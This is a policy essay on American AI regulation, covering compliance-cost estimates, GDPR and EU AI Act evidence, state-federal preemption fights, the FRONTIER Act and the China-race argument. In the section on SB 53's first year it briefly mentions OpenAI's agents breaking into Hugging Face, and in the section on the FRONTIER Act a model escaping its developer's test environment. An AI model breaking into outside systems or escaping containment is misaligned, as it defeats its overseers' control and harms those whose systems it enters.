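A broad rule on the use of AI can cost much more, according to the same article. California's economists estimated that a business would spend between $21,874 and $32,810 in the first year to comply with the state's rules on automated decisions. The rules could apply to as many as 52,326 businesses, and the economists put the first-year total at $835 million. At the lawyers' wage, the Commerce Department's reports would have cost the whole industry about $500,000. Either estimate could be off by a factor of ten and California's rules would still cost more.

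### Krishnan's objections

The writer Rohit Krishnan agreed with most of Alexander's points but not with his conclusion. In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argued that a company can't confine safety work to a separate department with its own budget, because evaluators need answers from engineers, engineers wait for decisions, and the whole organization slows down. Krishnan thought this "coordination friction" could be a far greater burden than the evaluators' salaries, especially if AI is speeding up its own development and each week of delay matters.

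Krishnan's example was Facebook, where about 2,000 of 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, worked in the legal department. He believed that the strain on the business was far greater than 2.5 percent. If the department slowed everyone else by 5 percent, for example, the company would lose the equivalent of 3,900 employees' work, about twice what the department itself could do.

But Krishnan gave no evidence that the lawyers slowed everyone else by 5 percent, or by any other amount. The number of lawyers doesn't show how much time their colleagues lose. A legal department also handles contracts, patents and lawsuits, which would exist without any safety law. Facebook has to follow privacy, competition and consumer law for billions of users, while SB 53 mainly requires a developer to publish documents and report serious incidents. Krishnan acknowledged that Facebook presumably thinks the lawyers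 prevent enough trouble to justify the slowdown. The example is a good reason to look for indirect costs, but it doesn't show whether Alexander's 1 percent is too low.

Krishnan also suspected that the brilliant 22-year-olds AI companies want to hire would dislike more compliance work. One reader, who like Krishnan had only personal impressions to go on, replied that the strong researchers they knew mostly wanted to build AGI with some care, and that many had moved to Anthropic.

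Krishnan's other main objection was that rules accumulate. He pointed to financial regulation after 2008 and aviation security after September 11, where sensible safeguards led to an apparatus that kept growing. Illinois fits this pattern because it added audits a year after California and New York had passed lighter laws. California went the other way when it followed the vetoed SB 1047 with SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the new law dropped the audits and the duties before training. It also capped penalties at a flat sum, while the earlier bill had allowed up to 30 percent of a model's compute cost for repeated violations. Colorado cut back its act as well. But neither stricter version had taken effect, so these cases don't show that legislators will loosen a rule once companies are following it.

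Company records could settle much of the disagreement. A developer knows when each model finished training, when the safety tests ended, and whether lawyers or something else delayed the release. It could also have engineers log their hours on legal requirements for a few months. Alexander would be right if those hours came to about 1 percent of engineers' time and legal work seldom delayed releases, while Krishnan would be right if it regularly held up finished models for weeks.

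The records would also have to separate what the law requires from what the company would have done anyway. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), observes that only the modest state bills that mirrored industry practice became law. This is a problem for Krishnan, who thinks a lot of safety work is "good old fashioned engineering work". If he is right, developers would do that work without a law, so its cost can't be attributed to regulation.

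### Evidence from Europe's data protection law

Most of the evidence on projects that never started concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union began to enforce in May 2018. The regulation requires companies to protect personal data, obtain people's consent to collect it, and correct or erase it on request. Opponents of AI regulation often cite the GDPR. The Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* called Europe "a cautionary foil" and argued that the EU's AI Act repeats the GDPR's mistakes.

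The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman studied how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) affected venture capital by comparing deals in European and American startups from January 2014 to April 2019 (INFORMS, *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*, 2021). The number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1 percent relative to the United States. The drop was 34 percent for early-stage deals and about 31 percent for startups that relied heavily on data. The researchers thought one likely reason was that investors couldn't tell what regulators in different countries would accept.

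Some of the missing money may have gone to American startups, in which case the gap between the two regions would overstate Europe's loss. Jia, Jin and colleagues later found in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* that American investors had made fewer deals in the EU and favored startups closer to home. These investors partly made up for this by joining deals that European investors led. But the original study found a similar drop when it compared the EU with the rest of the world, so a shift to America can't explain the whole drop.

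*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reported even larger effects among phone apps. It followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the GDPR had driven out about a third of them and that the number of new apps had fallen by half.

Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, objected that the study had no control group and had overlooked Google's purge of outdated and low-quality apps. More than 116,000 apps disappeared from Google's store in a single day, over a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store shrank by only about a tenth afterwards, and it had already been shrinking. Kollnig and Binns accepted that the GDPR might have made some apps unviable. But nobody can tell from these numbers how many apps left because of the law and how many Google removed, so the study is a poor basis for predicting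 the effects of AI rules.

The evidence on ordinary businesses is better. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider, covering tens of thousands of firms. Two years after the GDPR took effect, European firms were storing 26 percent less data than comparable American firms and doing 15 percent less computing. The paper estimates that the law raised the cost of data by about 22 percent. Because data is a small part of most firms' spending, total production costs rose by only 0.6 percent in software and 0.1 percent in manufacturing. The increase still came to €18.1 billion a year across the industries studied.

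Alexander and Krishnan could each cite this study in support of their position. The rise in total costs was tiny (0.6 percent), as Alexander would expect, but firms changed their behavior far more than such a small rise would suggest. The estimate also leaves out multinational companies and any loss of innovation, the cost that most concerns Krishnan.

The GDPR resembles Colorado's original AI act more than SB 53. It applies to more than 20 million firms, and it most affected new startups and smaller companies, which the frontier laws mostly exempt. Its lesson about uncertainty is more relevant to frontier developers, whose investors could also hesitate if nobody knew what a regulator would accept, particularly under a law that let officials block a release.

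### A French threshold

Exempting small companies from regulation can discourage them from growing and innovating. In France, a firm that reaches 50 employees has to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and take on several other duties. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* that many firms stay just below that size, and that firms just below it are unusually unlikely to innovate. Firms usually innovated more when demand for their exports grew, but those just under the threshold responded much less.

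The economists estimated that the rules acted like a 2.6 percent tax on profits and reduced innovation across the economy by 5.7 percent, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. This supports Krishnan's view that a modest burden can do disproportionate damage. But the rules discouraged only small improvements. Firms near the threshold still pursued radical inventions, perhaps because a big success would take them well past 50 employees and make the extra duties worthwhile.

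Frontier AI is closer to radical innovation than to small improvements. A company that spends billions of dollars on training won't keep its revenue under $500 million to avoid publishing a safety framework. A smaller developer might keep a model just below 10^26 operations, but too few companies are near that threshold for anyone to repeat the French study. Research on labor rules is also divided. Aghion and colleagues cite a study of multinational firms in which job protection reduced radical innovation but not small improvements, the opposite of the French result.

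### The EU AI Act

Nobody can yet measure what the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems cost, because most companies don't have to follow them. The European Commission forecasts added costs of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026). A company with 20 of these systems would pay roughly €480,000 to €810,000. Fines for practices that the law prohibits can reach €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue.

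Critics of the act think its requirements are excessive regardless of the forecast. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complained of "overregulation and excessive demand on high-risk AI systems". European lawmakers partly agreed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that supporters said the package would save €5 billion by 2029, a figure that covers changes to privacy, cookie and data rules as well as the AI Act.

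The European Parliament approved the AI changes in June 2026. The Council, which represents the member states, held the final vote on June 29, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Companies with standalone high-risk systems now have until December 2, 2027. The Parliament said in a press release, *AI Act* (2026), that the changes kept the law's main provisions. That disappointed Raposo, who called the changes "more cosmetic than real". Mills also noted that companies had gained time but would face the same costs. Stan's *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (2026) reported that industry groups thought the EU was deregulating too slowly, while digital-rights groups thought it had gone too far.

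The delay shows that European lawmakers came to worry about the burden, but not how large the burden is. Americans can also learn little about frontier rules from the forecast, because it covers systems for particular high-risk uses. The Omnibus is some evidence against Krishnan's claim that rules only accumulate, since the Commission wants to loosen the GDPR too, after companies have spent years complying with it.

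### Can rules help innovation?

Some scholars think regulation can pay for itself. In 1995, Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules push companies to find better methods, and that the gains can offset part of the cost of complying or even exceed it. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, applies the argument to AI and contends that clear rules would reduce uncertainty and attract investment. He cites a 2017 review of research, which found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology.

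He also draws on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who argues in her 2024 article *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* that countries don't have to choose between regulation and innovation. Bradford blames Europe's weakness in technology mainly on other factors, such as its fragmented market and shortage of risk capital. Her argument is a good reason not to attribute every difference between Europe and America to regulation, but it doesn't show that regulation helps.

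The argument has several weak points when applied to AI. Abiri writes that investment flows towards regulated markets, yet venture deals in Europe fell after the GDPR. The theory is also hard to test because it covers only "well-designed" regulation, so its supporters can blame any costly rule on bad design. And a carmaker that develops a cleaner engine to satisfy a regulator can sell that better engine, but publishing a safety framework doesn't improve an AI developer's product. Testing may fit the argument better, since customers also want models that don't misbehave.

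Rules reduce uncertainty only if companies can tell what they mean. Khan found that OpenAI's proposed federal framework based several duties on "severe risk" without defining the term. She also pointed out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and that four years later officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report.

The argument that regulation protects public trust is stronger. One developer's accident can damage public confidence in all of them, so each company benefits when its rivals are careful, but no company can force the others to be. Alexander made a related argument, that a small rule now might prevent a much harsher one after a disaster. He thought adding 1 percent to training costs would probably be worth it if safety laws halved the chance of a catastrophe in the near future. Nobody has shown that the current laws reduce the risk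 by anything like half, but whether a law is worthwhile depends on its benefits as well as its cost.

### The first year of SB 53

California's law has applied since January 2026, but it doesn't require developers to disclose what they spend to comply, and no frontier developer seems to have done so.

Indirect evidence suggests that the burden on developers is light. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). OpenAI probably wouldn't have asked for this if it found the law crippling, although it also had a reputation to repair after its agents broke into Hugging Face. AEI, Rinehart's think tank, has also become more supportive of this kind of law. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) called mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too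 fast for detailed rules.

Developers have also kept releasing frontier models, and by METR's estimate Anthropic has been speeding up. They might have moved faster without the law, but any slowdown has been too small for outsiders to see.

Costs may change as California works out how to apply the law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists choices that could shape the law for years, including which companies it should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports. A framework that takes a few employees a month to write is a minor expense even for a developer just over the revenue threshold. If officials started asking for revisions before each release, the law would begin to cause the kind of delay that Krishnan fears.

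## One national law or many state laws

A developer that can easily follow California's law might still struggle with fifty different versions of it. Congress could prevent that through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. It can list the kinds of rules states may not make, or regulate a subject so thoroughly that courts conclude it left states no room to make their own rules. Republicans have been trying to preempt state AI laws since 2025, but Congress hasn't passed any of their proposals.

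### The complaint about a patchwork

A company that sells software nationwide has to follow the rules of every state where it has customers. Its lawyers have to read each law, and its engineers may have to build different versions of the product. A small firm has less revenue to pay for this work. If ten states adopted different rules on automated decisions, each as costly as the state's economists expected California's rules to be, a business that had to repeat all the work for each state would pay roughly $220,000 to $330,000 in the first year. Much of the work would carry over from one state to another, so the true figure would be lower.

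Politicians often bring China into the argument. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" with fifty different state laws (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

Supporters of preemption also object that one large state can set policy for the whole country. Developers sell the same models everywhere, so a Texan may use a model that was tested to comply with California law, even though Texans can't vote for California's legislators. This objection is fair, but it weakens the complaint that developers would have to follow fifty different sets of rules. If they follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere, they have only one set to follow, and the dispute is about who should write it.

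The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois differ on deadlines and audits, but a developer that meets the shortest deadline and hires an auditor, as Illinois requires, has met most of the other two states' requirements. The main duties don't apply to small firms. The argument that a patchwork of state laws burdens companies is stronger for laws on how AI is used, such as Colorado's, which cover ordinary businesses and could vary much more between states.

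Defenders of state laws reply that Congress has left AI regulation to the states. Members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). But *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the only one with a plausible chance of passing before the elections was a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs.

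State officials also say they are responding to existing harm. JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) describes a letter in which attorneys general warned Congress about scams, "delusional" chatbot outputs that endanger mental health, and AI tools that engage children "in highly inappropriate ways".

Counts of state AI bills can make the patchwork look worse than it is, because most bills never pass and many of those that do are narrow. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) mentions a New York law on AI in advertising and California measures on chatbots and deepfake pornography, which most businesses can ignore. Companies still have to track bills that might pass, and Colorado's first act showed that a state can adopt a broad law and later reconsider it.

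### The moratorium and the executive order

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into President Trump's budget bill. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that it would have covered nearly any law that limited or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. It would have exempted laws that made AI easier to adopt, and it included no federal safety rules to replace the state ones.

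Forty state attorneys general, including Republicans from Ohio, Tennessee and Utah, urged Congress to drop the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. According to KSL's *AI regulation ban meets opposition from state attorneys general*, they called it "irresponsible" to stop the states while Congress did nothing. Senator Ted Cruz championed the moratorium, and its supporters tried to save it by shortening it to five years. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The vote overstates the opposition, because even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once it was bound to fail. But too few senators in either party had been willing to block state laws without replacing them.

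Trump tried again in November, asking Congress to block state AI laws through the annual defense bill (Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws*, 2025). Thirty-six attorneys general from both parties opposed the ban (NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*). In a separate letter, the California Attorney General called the states "laboratories of democracy" whose laws often become models for federal ones. Congress left the ban out of the defense bill.

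In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A president can't repeal state laws by order, so Trump told federal agencies to pressure the states instead. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, reviewed the results in a June 2026 commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation. He found that the Justice Department was the only agency to meet its March 11 deadline, which it did by setting up a task force to sue states.

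The Commerce Department had not carried out the funding threat by then. It was supposed to identify "onerous" state laws and deny some federal broadband money to the states that had them, but it had published neither the list nor the funding policy. The Federal Communications Commission was waiting for that list before considering a federal disclosure standard that would override state ones. The Federal Trade Commission had promised in April to explain "very soon" how its powers over deceptive practices might preempt state laws, but had not done so two months later.

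The lawsuits had achieved more. In xAI's case against Colorado, which the task force had joined, the court blocked enforcement of the state's AI act three days after the state agreed to hold off. But Colorado was already preparing a replacement, so the outcome wasn't due to the lawsuit alone. The Justice Department can challenge only one law at a time, and it must persuade a court that the law is unconstitutional or conflicts with federal law. Jung expected the department to find this harder without a private company like xAI as the plaintiff.

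By March 2026 the White House had turned back to Congress. Its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence asked for a law to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens". That month Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would override state laws that conflicted with it. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) permanent and having it help agencies develop voluntary best practices. Jung thought their bill could displace state laws without expressly preempting them, but a court might hesitate to decide that voluntary best practices leave no room for state laws.

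### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a House draft that offered something to each camp. It would impose federal audits and reporting duties on the largest developers and bar states from regulating how developers build models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the sponsors' argument that AI's risks cross state lines and that protections "that depend on your zip code are not enough."

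Most of the safety duties in the 269-page draft came from the state laws. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework and hire an "independent verification organization", a private auditor licensed by CAISI. Twice a year, the auditor would check whether the developer was following the law and whether its safeguards were good enough, which is harder to judge than what Illinois's auditors have to check. A violation could cost $1 million a day.

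In return, the draft would stop states from "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years. DLA Piper and the Future of Privacy Forum thought this could override the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, although the Washington Examiner reported that the Illinois law would survive. The federal audit and reporting duties would also expire after three years. Developers would have a year to hire their first auditor, so audits might be required for only two years.

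The draft pleased few people outside Congress. NetChoice, a technology trade group, complained of an "aggressive auditing regime" that could expose trade secrets. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, liked the audits but wanted the states to keep leading. Another safety group told Congress the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Public Citizen, a consumer group, warned the duties would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them.

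Preemption of state laws drew the most opposition. The conservative Republican Chip Roy called it a "non-starter", and the leaders of two labor unions gave the bill a "hard no". The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". A federal ceiling stops states from requiring more than the national law does, whereas a federal floor sets a minimum that they can exceed.

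Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that more than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft. They said it would override state laws on AI development without a federal framework to replace them. They were wrong about catastrophic risk, for which the draft had a detailed framework, but right about much else. A state law against training models on child abuse material, or one that made developers test for discrimination against workers, could also count as regulating development, and the draft's safety framework didn't address either problem. The lawmakers expected technology companies to use the draft's vague wording in court to challenge laws that Congress never meant to override.

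### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23 the same sponsors introduced a shorter bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. The table compares it with the June draft, based on the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and accounts of the draft by the law firms and the Future of Privacy Forum.

| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July bill) |
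|---|---|---|
| "Large" developer | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| "Very large" developer | No such tier | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Check that the developer follows its own rules | Every six months | Every year, for large developers |
| Check that the safeguards are adequate | Every six months, for large developers | At least every six months, for very large developers |
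| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Usual maximum penalty | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |
| State rules it overrides | Rules that specifically regulate model development | New duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents |
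| Length of preemption | Three years | No expiry date |

The lower revenue threshold would cover a company that has spent billions of dollars on AI but has fairly modest sales. Very few developers would face the heaviest duties. The Republican co-sponsor Scott Franklin said in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that this would let smaller companies build technology "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape".

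The bill also deals with some gaps in the state laws. Losing control of a frontier model would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody got hurt, so developers would probably have to report another break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Houchin, who had warned about the patchwork in June, cited a model that had escaped its developer's test environment that week and said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

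This bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". No state can do this under its current safety law. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals only if the Secretary found that the danger remained. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

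The Secretary could block a model, but developers wouldn't need permission before releasing one. They would also get protections that the administration's voluntary review lacks. A developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in court. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model by citing imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it harder to impose export controls like those placed on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, if officials gave that reason for them.

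The auditors would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, which nobody can measure well. A model with enormous benefits could pass this test despite a considerable chance of disaster. The developer would choose and pay its own auditor. The Commerce Department would check the auditor's independence and could revoke its license, but people harmed in a catastrophe could sue the auditor only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

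The new preemption clause addresses much of the state lawmakers' letter. States could still regulate the use of AI, protect minors and enforce general laws that don't target AI developers. Rules on copyrighted training data or discrimination seem to fall outside the clause, because its limits on disclosure and audits apply only to catastrophic risks. The word "new" in the clause might let California argue that its existing law remains in force, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause targets.

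The clause also has no expiry date, which matters more to the AGI-governance camp than the narrower wording. If models became much more dangerous and Congress deadlocked, no state could respond with stricter audits. Officials could update the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but they could only raise, not lower, the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending. This should reassure those who fear that regulators will gradually extend the rules to startups. But if smaller models proved dangerous, as Governor Newsom warned they might when he vetoed SB 1047, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

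The bill would also reduce the patchwork of state laws less than its sponsors suggest. It would replace three similar laws that apply to a few rich companies, but leave in place the rules on using AI that could differ most between states and burden small firms. A hospital or employer that uses AI in all fifty states would still have to follow each state's rules on using it.

### What each side would accept

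Both camps have good reasons to want a national law. The AGI-governance camp would get rules that bind frontier developers wherever they are, administered by officials with access to classified intelligence. The competitiveness camp would get predictable rules and protection from the strictest state's laws. They disagree about how demanding the national law should be and whether states may go further.

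The White House wants a light national standard and an end to burdensome state laws. The libertarian Cato Institute would also accept a federal law if it were light enough. Writing for Cato in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) said that Congress could address "core concerns without sacrificing AI innovation".

OpenAI has been willing to accept more than that, including federal testing before release if the testers have a deadline. Its request that California strengthen SB 53 suggests it can accept state laws for now. Anthropic wants a stricter federal law and weaker preemption. It has argued that courts should read any preemption clause narrowly and resolve ambiguity "in favor of preserving state authority". Amodei's November plan would leave states mostly free to go further.

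State officials disagree about preemption more than their joint letters suggest. The 200 lawmakers opposed any preemption, but Colorado's Democratic attorney general, Phil Weiser, wrote in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress* that the best system would preempt state authority "in most areas" and let state attorneys general enforce effective federal standards. He objected to blocking the states before such standards existed. The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to meeting his conditions, since state attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue developers. Their lawsuits would be put on hold, however, if the federal government sued over the same violation.

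Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, called the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing the risks of frontier AI. He liked that it relies on licensed auditors instead of writing detailed technical standards into law, because best practices will change. One of its co-sponsors, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, called it "not perfect" and only a first step. He wanted a bill that could pass before the current Congress ended. In September it was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. If it doesn't pass before January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

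### The new Congress

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take control in January. They plan many bills on AI systems and data centers, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) also reported on their ambitions. Steinhauser hopes they will pass the AI Kill Switch Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act.

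Trump can veto any AI bill that congressional Democrats pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, recalled that Trump said before the elections he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expected stiff opposition from the administration. But Giella noted that AI is one of the few subjects on which the parties sometimes agree, and thought Trump might have to reconsider.

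Steinhauser said a poll by his group, which campaigns for safety rules, found just before the elections that 81 percent of voters wanted candidates who supported AI safety. He did not give the wording of the question. Few people would say they prefer unsafe AI, so the result is weak evidence of what voters would give up for safety. A more useful poll would ask voters to choose between stricter testing and faster progress, and would mention competition with China to only half of them to see whether it changed their answers.

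Preemption may be the hardest part of any deal. The White House wants it, and Trump has little reason to sign a strict safety law without it. But Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, has denounced "any and all efforts" to preempt the states. A bill that followed her view would leave stronger state laws in force.

Londono sees the threat of a veto as an opportunity for light-touch regulation, because Democrats can't enact a strict law without Trump's signature or many Republican votes. But Democrats may prefer no federal law to a light one, because a deadlock would leave the state laws in place. Illinois's audits, for example, will begin in 2028 unless Congress or a court stops them.

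## The argument that regulation helps China

The competitiveness camp's most serious objection to strict federal or state AI rules is that they would help China. In the strongest form of this argument, a rule could make American AI somewhat safer and still be a mistake, because it binds only the developers that American law can reach. If those developers slow down while Chinese ones carry on, the Chinese Communist Party may get the most powerful AI first and use it to monitor its citizens, hack other countries and strengthen its army. Americans would then face the dangers of advanced AI anyway, with less influence over the companies that build it.

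OpenAI and Google made versions of this argument in March 2025, when the White House asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan. Abiri quotes both submissions in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". It said state rules could weaken the economy and national security, and it proposed a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government. Google wrote that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a global competition in AI. It complained that policymakers had dwelt on AI's risks and often ignored the harm misguided regulation can do, and it asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models.

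The administration released the plan that summer. Its first line said the United States was in a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan called for removing regulatory barriers and discouraging states from regulating AI.

### How the race story spread

The story of an AI race with China dates to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American technology and defense firms used the plan. That year Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Scale AI and Palantir, which sell AI to the military, cited China when they called for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and both won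 large contracts. In 2021 a federal commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, recommended that the Pentagon spend five times as much on AI.

The Biden and Trump administrations then used the idea of a race with China to justify different policies. Several of Joe Biden's officials believed that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance, so they concentrated on denying China advanced chips. President Trump's officials used the race to justify deregulation. On the day Trump returned to office, he revoked Biden's AI order and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, because it had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same.

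Lobbyists used this argument against particular bills. A website that Andreessen Horowitz paid for warned Californians that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 a group with funding from Meta ran advertisements about the AI race, and the group's chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would let China "surge ahead". OpenAI's submission to the White House mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it as a reason to relax copyright rules.

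Transformer considers the story overstated and harmful, but accepts that some people who tell it are sincere. The publication discloses its own connections to the dispute. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, focuses on global catastrophic risks and has close links with Anthropic.

### Five premises

For the argument to work against a particular rule, five things have to be true:

1. An American lead in AI matters, and the United States can keep it.
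2. The rule slows American developers enough to matter.
3. China's developers face less delay from their own government.
4. No other policy could make up the loss more cheaply.
5. Leading brings more security than the lighter rules cost.

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, sets out a version of the argument with three premises and rejects all of them. He thinks people who would sacrifice regulation to win the race assume a "durable lead", "low drag" and a "net security benefit". Despite its name, the "low drag" premise is that removing licensing, testing and disclosure rules would speed developers up enough to matter in the race.

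Abiri's main evidence against this premise comes from other industries. The Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress gave the agency more money and set fixed deadlines. In Britain, a program that lets financial firms test products under a regulator's supervision cut approval time by 40 percent. Firms that completed the tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers.

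These examples are useful for designing a license because they show that a regulator works faster with good funding and a deadline. But most American AI developers don't currently need a license, and the examples don't show that requiring one would be faster. The investment figure may also reflect which firms joined the British program, since promising firms were probably more likely to get in and finish. Abiri himself mentions a failure, the Dodd-Frank Act, which he says raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest.

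Abiri doesn't treat China's own rules or alternative policies as separate premises, but they should be separate because either could defeat the argument even if American rules burdened American developers. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, so its developers may face delays too. Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten that decisions about chip exports affect the American lead far more than any safety law under discussion.

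### What counts as winning

People who want America to win mean different things by it. Biden's advisers mostly meant building AGI first. Sacks wants the world to run on American chips and software, and his former White House colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". In *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for keeping a large lead over China, Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line. The company expects an ongoing contest on four fronts: how capable a country's models are, how widely its own people use them, how much of the world depends on them, and how well its society copes with the economic upheaval. It considers model capability the most important.

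The definition of victory affects which rules are dangerous. A rule that delays frontier models could decide who builds AGI first, but laws like Colorado's original act are more worrying if victory means market share or adoption.

China also may not be trying to build AGI first. The country's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It focuses on getting AI into many industries, and the government hasn't pooled the country's compute for a single project. Rohit Krishnan warned in Strange Loop Canon against relying on this. He noted that the Communist Party has often redirected huge sums towards what it came to see as strategic opportunities, and that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said he believes in superintelligence. China's published plans are good evidence of what its government wants now, but they could change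 within months if American companies showed that AI could rapidly improve itself.

### Whether being first brings lasting power

In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander argued that no country gained lasting power over others by winning the race for electricity, cars or computers. Thomas Edison, Karl Benz and Bill Gates got rich, but every developed country now has all three technologies. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or doesn't. Alexander thought AI was more like the stealth bomber. When America built one, its enemies had slightly worse planes, and a country two years behind in AI would likewise have slightly worse AI.

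He leaves out some examples that support the case for racing. Britain industrialized first and dominated world trade for much of the nineteenth century. But its head start lasted decades, while the American debate is about a lead of months.

A lead of a few months can still be valuable if the leader uses it well. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April 2026, and that month the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs than they had fixed in all of 2025. Anthropic argued that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it to find and exploit those bugs. Anthropic also thinks a lead can grow, because a developer with more compute can run more experiments, find better methods and use its best models to build the next ones.

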